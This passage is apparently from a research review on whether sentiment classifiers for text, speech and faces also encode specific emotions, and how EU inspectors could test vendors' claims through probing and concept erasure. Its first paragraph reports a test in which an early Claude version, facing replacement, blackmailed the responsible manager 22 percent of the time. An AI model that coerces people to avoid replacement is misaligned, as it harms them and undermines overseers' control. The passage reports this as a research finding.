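In another test, Claude acted as a company's AI assistant and learned that the manager in charge of replacing it was having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed him 22 percent of the time. Steering it toward desperation made blackmail more common, and steering it toward calm made blackmail rarer. Desperation and calm differ in both valence and arousal, so this comparison doesn't show that two negative emotions have different effects.

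The words that each vector promotes are better evidence of emotion-specific effects. In Claude, the vector for "sad" directly raised the probability of words such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely". The vector for "angry" did the same for "rage" and "fury", and the vector for "afraid" did so for "panic" and "terror". All three emotions are negative, so valence can't explain why the words differ. But these effects are on what the model is likely to write next, not on how it judges whether a text is negative.

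Reichman and colleagues tried to change which emotion a model recognises in a text. For each target emotion, they trained a small module to alter the model's representation of the text so that the model would label it with that emotion, and used a penalty to discourage changes in meaning. The table shows how often two models gave the target label before and after the alteration, averaged over nine sets of texts.

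| Target | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after | Ministral, before | Ministral, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 15% | 99% | 15% | 60% |
| Anger | 17% | 62% | 20% | 99% |
| Fear | 6% | 68% | 5% | 93% |
| Disgust | 2% | 92% | 2% | 91% |

A change in valence alone couldn't make a model output "anger" in one case and "sadness" in another, so the modules must have altered something more specific. But Reichman and colleagues trained the modules to produce exactly those answers, and a module could succeed by pushing the model towards the word "anger" without changing how it represents the text. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the modules can control these answers than that the model normally produces them in the same way.

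Sun and colleagues steered valence and arousal separately. Strengthening arousal in Llama 3.1 8B made its writing more intense but hardly changed its sentiment, so the model can vary at least one part of emotion independently of sentiment. Lowering arousal also increased refusals from 8 to 86 percent on one set of test requests, while steering in random directions had no systematic effect. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because typical refusal words, such as "sorry", differ in arousal from typical words of agreement. If so, the steering may work through word choice rather than anything like a mood.

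None of these experiments tests whether a model relies on a representation of anger when it labels a customer's message negative. Khan and colleagues came closest when they removed emotion directions from small Qwen2.5 models and found that sentiment accuracy fell only a little. General models can use representations of emotion to write and make choices, but that doesn't show that a sentiment classifier uses them to choose among its three labels.

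### Whose emotion the model represents

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude represents the current speaker's emotion and the other person's emotion along different directions. For the same emotion, the two directions were nearly at right angles. A probe trained only on customers' words in call transcripts might therefore miss what the model represents about a customer's emotion while the agent is talking.

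The vectors also mostly track the emotion that matters at that point in the text, rather than a person's lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find the lasting state by training a probe on dialogues in which a character felt one of 15 emotions. The probe was right 76 percent of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39 percent when the conversation was about a neutral topic, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A probe trained to detect fear in a caller who sounds calm could fail in the same way.

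Zhang and Zhong found a longer-lasting signal. Their probe could detect a user's original emotion from the model's representations hundreds of tokens into its reply, especially if the user was angry or afraid. The two results are compatible, because a model replying to an angry user keeps writing in a soothing or apologetic way. The probe could detect the user's anger from the reply even if the model didn't store that anger continuously.

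### The same emotion in different languages

Ries and colleagues compared how three general models represent emotion words in English, French, Spanish and Mandarin personal stories. In all three models, "angry" was among the five nearest neighbours of the English word "frustrated". The nearest neighbours of the Spanish "frustrado" included words for discouraged and distressed, but none for angry or furious. Ries and colleagues report a similar difference for French, although "furieux" (furious) was among the five nearest neighbours of "frustré" in every model.

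The models probably learned these differences from how people use the words. Psychologists had already found that frustration is closer to anger in English than in Spanish or French. A bank that trained a frustration probe on English calls and used it in Spain might therefore mark some discouraged customers as angry. Checking the words' valence would do little to reveal this mistake, since these emotions are all unpleasant.

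Text models' representations of emotion words have a good deal in common across languages. After Ries and colleagues removed the general similarity between words of the same language, 61 to 81 percent of translation pairs fell into the same group in the models' middle layers, compared with 16 to 21 percent by chance. They studied the emotion words themselves, so their results don't show how well a model would recognise an unnamed emotion in each language.

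### What a sentiment product could inherit

SentriLlama, built by Di Palma and colleagues, shows the simplest way a sentiment classifier can inherit information about emotions from a general model. It keeps the layers of a Llama model up to a chosen point, removes the rest and adds a small classifier, which is the only part trained on sentiment labels. The largest version classified film reviews with 92 to 96 percent accuracy. It includes the Llama model's first layer, from which a separate classifier identified six emotions with 87 percent accuracy.

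A customer who bought this product for sentiment analysis would therefore also receive an encoder whose output can be used to decode emotion, and the vendor could add an emotion classifier without changing the encoder. However, the emotional information in the first layer may be little more than the customer's vocabulary.

It is harder to say how much emotional information remains when a vendor trains the whole encoder on sentiment. Zhang and Zhong made an indirect comparison by probing models before and after their developers fine-tuned them as chat assistants. They conclude that this training sharpens representations of emotion. When they gave both versions only the user's text, however, accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points in the four Qwen models but fell by 1.8 to 4.1 points in the three Llama models. Fine-tuning for another purpose evidently can leave most of the emotional information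 in place, though chat training covers many more topics than sentiment labels and may preserve more.

Encoders designed to represent whole texts are closer to what a sentiment vendor would use. *A Comparative Study on Affective Cues in Text Embeddings* (Ciani, Schweiger and colleagues, 2026) used the representations of twelve recent encoders to predict emotions under three psychological frameworks. For single words, the newest open encoders that accept instructions contained at least as much emotional information as commercial ones. For sentences, the best results came from commercial encoders and encoders tuned for particular tasks. That tuning wasn't necessarily for sentiment, so the result isn't evidence that sentiment labels improve the representation of emotion.

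Felbo and colleagues' emoji network remains the most direct evidence that a text model trained only for sentiment carries some information that distinguishes negative emotions from one another. The large general models distinguish emotions far better, and a product that uses one with little further training probably keeps much of that ability. There is still no measurement of how well a probe can tell anger, sadness and fear apart in an encoder before and after a vendor fully fine-tunes it on sentiment.

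## What has been found inside voice and face models

Evidence about voices and faces matters most for EU law, because the AI Act's emotion rules cover biometric data, which includes data from voices and faces. This evidence is more indirect than the evidence about text, because most of it comes from speech models trained to transcribe or to recognise emotion, and from face networks trained to identify people.

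### What tone and words contribute

Tone of voice mainly reveals arousal, and words mainly reveal valence. According to *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), angry and happy speech usually has high intensity and pitch, while sad and calm speech has low intensity. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also lists slow speech as a sign of sadness. A model using loudness, pitch and tempo should therefore distinguish the bank's furious caller from the widow, but it could easily confuse him with a delighted caller.

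Speech models used to predict arousal much better than valence. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, largely closed that gap and worked out why it had closed. They took encoders pretrained on unlabelled speech and fine-tuned them on podcast recordings that people had rated for arousal, dominance and valence. They measured agreement with the human ratings by

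CCC = 2ρσ_pσ_r / (σ_p² + σ_r² + (μ_p − μ_r)²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the predictions p and the ratings r, and μ and σ are their means and standard deviations. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, and it falls if the predictions are consistently too high or too low. The best models scored about .64 for valence, compared with .377 for an earlier system. For arousal they scored .745, the same as the earlier system.

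The improvement came largely from words. Wagner and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read transcripts of the podcasts in a neutral voice, so that only the words could convey emotion. One of the two best models still scored .426 for valence. When they froze its encoder and trained only the output layer, the score on the synthetic speech fell to .021. On the original recordings, freezing the encoder lowered the score by .235 for valence but only .049 for arousal. The same network without pretraining reached .624 for arousal and .123 for valence, so a model can learn arousal from 62 hours of labelled speech, but learning valence depends much more on pretraining.

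The models use words rather crudely. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, played one of them synthetic sentences about flights. On a scale from 0 to 1, it predicted an average valence of .692 for sentences with positive words, .565 for neutral ones and .395 for negative ones. Adding a negation to the negative sentences should have raised the predicted valence, but it fell slightly. The model had probably picked up a weak tendency for negations to go with unpleasant speech in the podcasts it was trained on.

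These models learned from emotion ratings, so they don't show what a voice model learns from sentiment labels alone. But sentiment is close to valence, so fine-tuning a voice model for sentiment would strongly favour learning words. It would favour representing arousal less, but arousal is so easy to detect from sound that the training probably wouldn't erase it. A model that represented both valence and arousal would separate anger from sadness quite well, but anger from fear badly.

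### Emotion inside speech-to-text encoders

A call-centre tool that analyses transcripts still needs software to produce them. One widely used speech recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, was trained on recordings paired with text, not on emotion labels. An early paper, *Reusing Neural Speech Representations for Auditory Emotion Recognition* (2018), found useful emotional information in another speech recogniser's representations, although one might expect them to leave out how the speaker felt.

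Koduru and colleagues tested Whisper with recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. The words therefore did not help identify the style. They trained linear probes on three speakers and tested them on the fourth. Accuracy rose from about 50 percent in the encoder's first layer to about 83 percent in its later layers, compared with 14 percent for guessing. Small neural networks did no better than the linear probes.

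Whisper's representations of different speaking styles scored between .92 and 1.00 on a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical. The probes could still tell the styles apart because a classifier can magnify small differences, as it can in a nearly collapsed sentiment model. However, the styles don't include anger or fear, and whispering and laughter are easy to detect from the sound. The experiment shows that Whisper retains a lot about how people speak, but it doesn't show that Whisper separates negative emotions.

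In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a frozen Whisper encoder to identify which of eight emotion categories a recording expressed. The probe was right 57.6 percent of the time for speakers who were not in its training data. Always choosing the most common category would have been right 23.7 percent of the time.

The probe on Whisper probably reached that score using arousal or something more specific, rather than valence alone. Valence alone could be enough in principle. No category exceeds 23.7 percent of the recordings, so a probe that detected only whether a recording was positive, neutral or negative, and always chose the most common emotion in that group, could be right up to 3 × 23.7 = 71 percent of the time. But it would have to detect valence very accurately from a frozen speech encoder, and Wagner and colleagues' frozen encoders predicted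 valence poorly.

The system that Hsu and colleagues built on top of Whisper gives stronger evidence. They kept Whisper's encoder frozen, connected it to a language model, and trained the connection and part of the language model to transcribe speech, name emotions and answer spoken questions. On CREMA-D, a collection of short sentences spoken by actors, the system named the right emotion 74.2 percent of the time. CREMA-D has six categories of roughly equal size: happiness, neutral and four negative emotions. A system that could detect only sentiment would be right

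(1 + 1 + 4 × ¼) / 6 = 50 percent

of the time. Even if the real system made no mistakes on happy and neutral recordings, it must have been right at least (6 × .742 − 2) / 4 = 61 percent of the time on the negative ones, where guessing gives 25 percent. The actors say the same emotionally neutral sentences in every emotion, so the words could not have helped much. And because the encoder was frozen, the data-processing inequality implies that its output already contained the differences between negative emotions.

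These emotions were acted and are probably clearer than those of real callers. Hsu and colleagues also split the collection by recording rather than by speaker, so the system had probably trained on other recordings of the actors it was tested on. On IEMOCAP, which includes improvised conversations, accuracy was 64.6 percent. But the same system also transcribed clearly read speech with only about 4 percent of words wrong, so one frozen encoder supported both accurate transcription and emotion recognition.

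Whisper carries other information that a transcript omits. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that a linear probe on one layer could identify a speaker's gender with 94.6 percent accuracy, and that accents could also be decoded.

### Does learning to transcribe remove emotion?

Training a model to transcribe speech seems to reduce, but not eliminate, the emotional information it carries. In *Enhancing Dialogue Annotation with Speaker Characteristics Leveraging a Frozen LLM* (2025), a system built on WavLM, a general speech encoder, recognised emotions with 65 percent accuracy, and systems built on Whisper, a transcription model, did worse. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) compared Whisper with a version trained to preserve the melody and rhythm of speech. Probes recovered less information about emotion, pitch, loudness and the speaker's identity from the original Whisper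 than from that version.

A general speech encoder can lose information about emotion during pretraining. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* points out that when an encoder learns by filling in hidden stretches of speech, the surrounding speech predicts the missing words better than the missing tone. This may be why *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that emotion is often clearest in the middle layers of such encoders.

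*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports an experiment that added recordings of isolated words, paired with their transcriptions, to the training data of a general audio model. The model's accuracy at recognising keywords rose by 76 points, while its accuracy at recognising emotions fell from 34.8 to 21.1 percent. So training on more speech can make a model worse at recognising emotions if the training rewards only recognising the words.

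The loss was easy to reverse. A short round of further training on CREMA-D, which is 120 times smaller than the corpus used before, raised emotion accuracy to 53.7 percent and lowered keyword accuracy by about six points. Some of that ability to recognise emotion may be new rather than recovered, because the extra training was meant to teach the model about tone. The distinction would make little difference to the bank's vendor. A speech recogniser that is poor at recognising emotion may need only a small labelled dataset to become much better at it.

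### Audio language models

An audio language model connects a speech encoder to a language model, so users can ask questions about a recording. Tests of such models' answers suggest that they barely pick up on tone of voice. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) played them neutral sentences spoken in emotional voices. The five models that accepted audio chose the right emotion between 16.5 and 34.9 percent of the time. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 16.9 percent. With laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, every model did worse than that strategy would have. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

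Koduru and colleagues asked three open models to describe the tone of their recordings in seven styles. The answers differed greatly from what probes could detect in the encoders.

| Model | Best probe on the encoder | Correct answers about tone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 54% |
| Chroma | 85% | 23% |

A probe on Qwen2-Audio's last layer identified the speaking style 79 percent of the time, but the model's answers depended almost entirely on the words. For "Go to hell!", it answered "angry" or "disgusted" in six of the seven styles.

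The scoring exaggerates the gap a little. Qwen2.5-Omni described some sad speech as "sleepy", which counted as wrong although it was a reasonable description of slow, quiet speech. Koduru and colleagues attribute this model's better results to its training, which also taught it to generate speech and so rewarded preserving tone. Its encoder is nearly identical to Qwen2-Audio's, so the encoder can't explain the difference.

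Other researchers have shown that audio models can use emotional information when the task requires it. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) identified units associated with each emotion in three models, including Qwen2.5-Omni. Switching off the units for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion and left recognition of the others largely intact. Valence alone can't explain such a specific effect. But the task was to name emotions, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would use the same units to judge sentiment.

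### Training on sentiment and testing for emotion

The closest voice equivalent of Felbo and colleagues' emoji experiment is *Sentiment-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition pre-training for enhanced Speech Emotion Recognition* (2022). It compared an encoder trained only to transcribe speech with one trained to transcribe speech and predict its sentiment. It then used each encoder to predict emotion ratings, with scores again given as CCCs.

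| Encoder's first training | Later training on emotion | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Output only | .503 | .378 | .438 |
| Transcription and sentiment | Output only | .508 | .403 | .483 |
| Transcription | Encoder and output | .649 | .393 | .544 |
| Transcription and sentiment | Encoder and output | .679 | .412 | .564 |

The first two rows are the most informative, because the encoder stayed frozen while the output learned to predict emotion. Sentiment training hardly affected arousal, and improved valence by .025 and dominance by .045. The dominance result is interesting because anger and fear differ in how much control a person feels. But the gain is small, and better prediction of dominance doesn't necessarily mean a probe could tell an angry voice from a frightened one. The encoder trained only to transcribe already contained most of the emotional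 information.

A vendor's choice of sentiment labels could matter more for voice than for text. The labels in this experiment came from transcripts. *Leveraging Pre-trained Language Model for Speech Sentiment Analysis* (2021) similarly used BERT to generate sentiment labels for training a voice model. A model trained on labels that depend only on the words gains little by detecting that someone said "fine" in an angry voice. It has to learn something about tone if annotators listen to the call and mark that "fine" as negative.

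The CMU-MOSEI dataset could provide a more direct test because it has sentiment and emotion labels for the same clips. *A Transformer-based joint-encoding for Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes it as 23,453 sentences from 1,000 speakers, each rated for sentiment from −3 to +3 and for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The clips come from YouTube videos and include the speaker's words, voice and face.

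Researchers have mostly used CMU-MOSEI to train models on both kinds of label together. *Multimodal Mixture of Low-Rank Experts for Sentiment Analysis and Emotion Recognition* (2025) trained a model this way that beat the previous best sentiment system by 1.17 points with five levels of sentiment and 1.4 points with seven. The paper credits the emotion labels with helping, although the two systems may also have differed in other ways. The text-only experiment by Nguyen-Thé and colleagues, which moved from sentiment to emotion, also used CMU-MOSEI.

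High accuracy on this dataset can mean very little. *A Transformer-based joint-encoding for Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* reports 89.2 percent accuracy at detecting fear from words and voice. Only about 1,900 sentences express fear, so a program that always answered "no fear" would be right

1 − 1,900 / 23,453 = 92 percent

of the time over the whole dataset. Many clips also express several emotions. *Multi-task Learning for Multi-modal Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2019) counts 11,050 with one emotion and 5,526 with two, so someone labelled angry may well be labelled sad too.

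Joint training shows that sentiment and emotion draw on similar features, but not what sentiment training does by itself, because the emotion labels also shape the encoder. A better experiment would probe a voice model before and after training it on the sentiment ratings alone, using negative clips that each express only one of anger, sadness or fear.

### Faces

A network trained to identify people should give the same answer whether someone is smiling or scowling, so its training doesn't directly reward it for recognising expressions. In *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, Colón, Castillo and O’Toole (2021) found that such a network, trained on 5.7 million images, represents expressions anyway. They gave it photographs of 58 actors posing seven expressions from five angles, and trained linear classifiers to recognise the expressions from the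 512 numbers in its final representation. They tested the classifiers on new actors seen from new angles.

Accuracy ranged from 76.8 percent for happiness to 42.0 percent for fear, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing. Anger, disgust and sadness fell in between. If the representations of anger, disgust, fear and sadness had been indistinguishable, a classifier would have given the same mixture of answers for all four, and its accuracies on them would have totalled at most 100 percent. They totalled at least 4 × 42 = 168 percent. The network therefore encoded differences between negative expressions, although nobody had trained it to recognise expressions.

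Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, checked how much of this ability comes from training on faces. They studied VGG-Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 people, and found that 1,259 of the 100,352 units in one late layer responded to expression but not to identity. A classifier trained on those units correctly identified six posed expressions in a new set of photographs 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 73.5 percent for human participants.

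Zhou and colleagues then tested the same classifier on photographs from everyday life and repeated the procedure with two other networks of almost the same design.

| Six expressions in everyday photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7% |
| Untrained network with random weights | 21.6% |
| Network trained to recognise objects | 23.3% |
| Network trained to identify people | 29.6% |
| Human participants | 46.8% |

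The identity network beat guessing by 13 points and the untrained network by about 5. Training on objects added little, so the rest of the identity network's lead seems to come from learning about faces in particular. When Zhou and colleagues turned the photographs upside down or scrambled them, all three networks fell close to the level of guessing, which suggests that simple features such as brightness and texture don't explain the results.

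However, the score of 29.6 percent on everyday photographs does not show whether the network can distinguish expressions of the same valence. A classifier that recognised happiness and surprise perfectly and guessed among the four negative expressions would score much higher, at 50 percent. The network scored 67.9 percent on the posed photographs, so it must have separated some negative expressions when actors displayed them clearly. It might still fail on subtler expressions, such as a customer's slight frown at a cash machine.

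In *Challenging the Classical View*, Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) found that expressions became easier to read from layer to layer in a smaller network trained to identify people, even as the network got closer to identifying the person. The features that distinguished expressions also moved closer to right angles with those that distinguished people. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that a network has to separate the two to recognise someone despite a change of expression, so learning about one helps with the other. A network they trained on expressions also came to carry information about identity.

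### What carries over to a sentiment model

The face results are evidence against the idea that a network must discard whatever its labels leave out. We can't use them to predict how well a sentiment model would separate anger from fear, because some differences between the two training tasks suggest it would do better than the face models and others suggest it would do worse.

A face model trained for sentiment has to use expressions, since a smile usually means positive and a scowl negative. An identity network benefits from expressions only indirectly, which is one reason to expect the sentiment model to represent them more strongly. But a representation must make many distinctions to identify 2,622 people and very few to assign three sentiment labels. Schwartz and colleagues' explanation also doesn't apply to a sentiment model, because it can give anger and fear the same label without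 separating them first.

The results for speech recognisers apply more directly to sentiment tools, because those that analyse voice often include a speech recogniser. *Speech Sentiment Analysis via Pre-trained Features from End-to-end ASR Models* (2019) proposes building sentiment models on a speech recogniser's representations and names customer service as an application. A vendor that freezes Whisper's encoder keeps its emotional information, but nobody appears to have measured how much remains if the vendor fine-tunes the encoder for sentiment.

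### What discarding the audio removes

An experiment by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues comes close to measuring what the transcript version of the bank's tool loses by discarding the audio. They transcribed the podcasts automatically, with about a third of the words wrong, and had a neutral synthetic voice read the transcripts aloud. The table shows how well their fine-tuned model's predictions agreed with the human ratings.

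| | Arousal | Dominance | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | .745 | .634 | .635 |
| Neutral speech made from transcripts | .041 | .048 | .386 |

More than half of the valence score remained, but almost none of the arousal or dominance scores did. This probably overstates the loss for a text model. The speech model had learned from real voices, where loudness is such a good guide to arousal that the model could predict it with little use of the words. A text model can detect arousal from swearing, or from a sentence such as "I can't stop shaking".

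How much information about emotion the bank loses depends on what its callers say. The man who has found a transfer he did not make will probably describe it, so the transcript shows a threat even if he sounds calm. If the furious caller says only "I'd like to ask about a charge again", his anger is in his voice, and the sentiment model never receives it. By the data-processing inequality, no later analysis of the words can recover it. A transcript that recorded the time of each word would be a partial exception, because it would preserve pauses and tempo.

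Even if a product discards the audio, its speech recogniser's encoder turns the caller's voice into representations during each call, and if the recogniser is a model like Whisper, emotion can be decoded from them. A product that outputs only a transcript and a sentiment label can therefore contain a component that processes voices and encodes information about emotion. Deleting the representations afterwards prevents anyone from probing that call later, but the vendor could still attach an emotion classifier to the encoder before the next call. The broad reading of the AI Act would therefore also cover dictation software and automatic subtitles, which makes it even harder to accept.

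The transcript version could also pick up tone if the vendor connected its sentiment classifier to the speech recogniser's encoder instead of to the transcript. The bank would still see a transcript and one of three labels, but the label could depend on how the caller sounded.

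## Whether the restriction can be checked and enforced

A bank that sees only a transcript and one of three labels can't tell whether its sentiment tool also analysed the caller's tone. It has to trust the vendor or get someone to check. The vendor might claim that the tool outputs no emotion, that it holds no information about emotion, or that it doesn't use emotion to judge sentiment. Each claim needs a different test, and a tool that passes one can fail another.

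| Claim | What an inspector needs | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs no emotion | The product, including every score it returns | The outputs barely help anyone tell anger from sadness on calls like those in the test |
| It holds no emotion information | The representations at every layer | The probes that the inspector tried found nothing |
| It does not use emotion | A way to change representations while the model runs, which usually means having the weights | Removing the emotional differences that the inspector found does not change the sentiment answers |

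### Testing the outputs

To test the first claim, an inspector collects negative calls that annotators agree are either angry or sad, in equal numbers and on similar subjects. She runs them through the product and records everything it returns, including confidence scores, alerts and decisions about where to route a call. She then trains a small classifier to guess the emotion from those values and tests it on new calls. If it is right on half of 1,000 new calls, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

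1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031

so the classifier's true accuracy is probably between 47 and 53 percent. A pass can't show that the outputs reveal nothing, but it can show that this classifier gets very little from them.

A vendor could truthfully say that its tool has no output called "anger" even though the tool's confidence scores differ between angry and sad callers. An inspector who looked only at the bank's dashboard would miss both this difference and any frustration alert that the vendor leaves switched off by default. She could also accuse the vendor wrongly. If the angry callers in her test have worse problems than the sad ones, the scores may differ only because the tool correctly rates their calls as more negative.

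### Testing the representations

The claim that a tool holds no emotion information is much harder to establish, and for most tools it is probably false. Even if an inspector's probes detect none in any layer, someone else's may detect some.

A vendor could more reasonably claim that its encoder makes emotions no easier to detect than a freely available encoder does. The inspector can test this by training the same kinds of probe on both. If the probes detect emotions no better on the vendor's encoder, removing it from the market would hardly hinder anyone who wanted to build an emotion detector.

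The vendor's own evidence can look stronger than it is. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied hospitals that share numerical representations of X-rays instead of the images. The recipients are supposed to use them to detect a collapsed lung, but the representations also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, which is a sign of past treatment. He and colleagues removed information about the tube with a standard method called LEACE and showed how two common checks can mislead.

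One check is to train a linear probe on the same data that the hospital used to fit LEACE. LEACE guarantees that this probe will fail, so its failure is not evidence about new patients. The other check is to compare a probe with someone who knows only the diagnosis. In 19,237 X-rays, 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without one. Given one image with a tube and one without, someone who knew only the diagnoses, and guessed when they matched, would pick out the one with the tube about 89 percent of the time. Probes on the altered representations could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though they did worse than this overall.

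A sentiment vendor could make the same mistake. A probe for anger across all calls might do no better than someone who knows only the sentiment labels, yet still separate angry callers from sad ones among the negative calls. He and colleagues tested only image models, but their argument does not depend on the input being an image.

### Removing emotion and keeping sentiment

A vendor can try to make its claim true through concept erasure, which changes a model's representations so that a chosen property can no longer be read from them. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), removes one probe's direction after another. Elazar and colleagues used it on BERT.

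INLP can remove too much. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) designed a test to make it as easy as possible for a probe to learn only the intended property. The probe still gave some weight to other features, so removing its direction would damage those too. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) reports that the number of rounds needed depends partly on the coordinates in which the representation is written, so a regulator couldn't sensibly require a fixed number.

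Belrose and colleagues developed LEACE as a one-step alternative in *LEACE* (2023). They proved that a linear classifier can't achieve a lower training loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every category has the same average representation. LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible:

r(h) = h − R⁺PR(h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, R rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, P picks out the directions correlated with the property, and R⁺ undoes the rescaling. When Belrose and colleagues tried to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable, while LEACE deleted only 17 dimensions. They also used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier could then do no better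 than guess the person's gender, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

Emotion is harder to remove from a sentiment model because some differences between emotions are differences in sentiment. Suppose that h contains only two numbers, that joy, anger and sadness are equally common, and that all texts expressing the same emotion have the same h. The first number separates joy from anger and sadness, and the second separates anger from sadness. The table shows what remains after three kinds of erasure.

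| What the vendor removes | Joy | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| All differences between emotions | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| The second number | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| The difference between anger and the rest | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Removing all differences between the emotions gives every text the same representation, so the tool can no longer judge sentiment. Removing only the second number merges anger with sadness but keeps both distinct from joy, as the vendor wants.

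The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to remove the direction that separates anger from all other texts. The average text that isn't angry is at (0.5, −0.5), so that direction is (−1, 1), and removing it leaves only the sum of the two numbers. Anger is then at 0, and so is the average of joy and sadness, so LEACE's guarantee holds and a linear probe trained to find anger among all texts does no better than a constant guess. The vendor could honestly report that it had erased anger and passed the standard test, even though a probe can still separate anger from sadness perfectly among negative texts, where anger is at 0 and sadness at −2.

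He and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a task with two labels and a sensitive property with two values. If the label and the property are statistically associated, the averages cannot be equalised both over the whole population and within each task label unless the representation loses its linear information about the task. They therefore propose a version of LEACE that equalises averages only within each task label, which in the example means removing the second number. On the X-rays, this version restored most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost at detecting a collapsed lung under ordinary LEACE, and the tube was about equally hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis.

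The same approach looks feasible for a longer list of emotions. Removing every difference between the averages of the 28 GoEmotions categories would mean removing up to 27 directions. Removing only the differences within the positive, negative and ambiguous groups would mean removing up to 11 + 10 + 3 = 24. The smaller version of BERT has 768 dimensions. How much the removal would reduce sentiment accuracy depends on how far those directions overlap with the ones that encode sentiment. They would overlap if, for example, annotators often marked sad callers as neutral.

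A nonlinear probe can still distinguish two emotions that have the same average. If angry texts lie at −2 and 2 on some scale and sad ones at −1 and 1, both average 0, but the probe can tell them apart by their distance from 0. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every nonlinear probe without damaging other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

Newer methods do better against nonlinear probes. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of biographies and then tested the result with three further kinds of probe, which recovered gender only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common gender would. Accuracy for professions stayed between 73 and 75 percent. On another dataset, always guessing the more common value of the erased property was right 50.1 percent of the time. A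 neural network was right 52.9 percent of the time and a method that compares each text with its nearest neighbours 57.3 percent, so testing with only the neural network would have made the erasure look more complete than it was.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a property became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions. This protection is crude, because a representation with fewer dimensions also has less room for other information.

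These experiments removed properties such as gender and parts of speech, so they don't show how well the methods would remove emotion from a sentiment model. Fitting the version of LEACE that works within each sentiment label requires texts labelled for both sentiment and emotion, so the vendor would have to collect the same labels needed to build an emotion detector. Erasure also protects only against people who receive the altered representation, because anyone who holds the whole model can read the original one or attach a probe to an earlier layer. Belrose and colleagues deal with earlier layers by applying LEACE to each layer in turn, but anyone with the weights can leave that step out.

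### Testing what the model uses

An inspector can test whether a tool uses emotion by removing the information that separates one negative emotion from another inside the model, as Elazar and colleagues did with grammatical information, and counting how many sentiment answers change. If removing random directions changes at least as many answers, the later part of the model probably doesn't depend on the information she removed.

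A pass may still be misleading. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports that a linear probe may find almost nothing after erasure even though the removed feature still affects the decision. The model may encode the feature nonlinearly, spread it over other units, or have already built its effect into later calculations. The inspector could also miss a model that adds up signs of anger and signs of grief, because removing only the difference between them leaves the total unchanged.

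A failed test can mislead if the erasure also damages other information in the model. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a general language model, and measured how badly it then predicted text. Its error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an older method that did more of this damage. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. Anyone who had used only the older method would have overestimated how much the model relied on that information. An inspector could make the same mistake about emotions and wrongly accuse a sentiment vendor.

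Nonlinear methods don't always help here. *MANCE* (2026) points out that one of them, Obliviator, can return fewer numbers than it receives. An inspector therefore can't always put the result back into the model and check its output.

### What inspectors can demand in the EU

Inspectors in the EU can check a vendor's description of its product for themselves. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 74* applies the general EU law on product inspections to every AI system within the AI Act's scope, including systems that are not high-risk. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), requires member states to give their authorities many powers, including the power to demand technical documents and data, open investigations on their own initiative and inspect premises without warning. Authorities can also buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer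 them. Covert purchases suit the output test well because the vendor can't prepare a special version for the inspector.

The same law gives authorities access to "embedded software" when they need it to assess compliance. That might let them obtain an encoder's weights, but a vendor could argue that a model running on its own servers is not embedded software.

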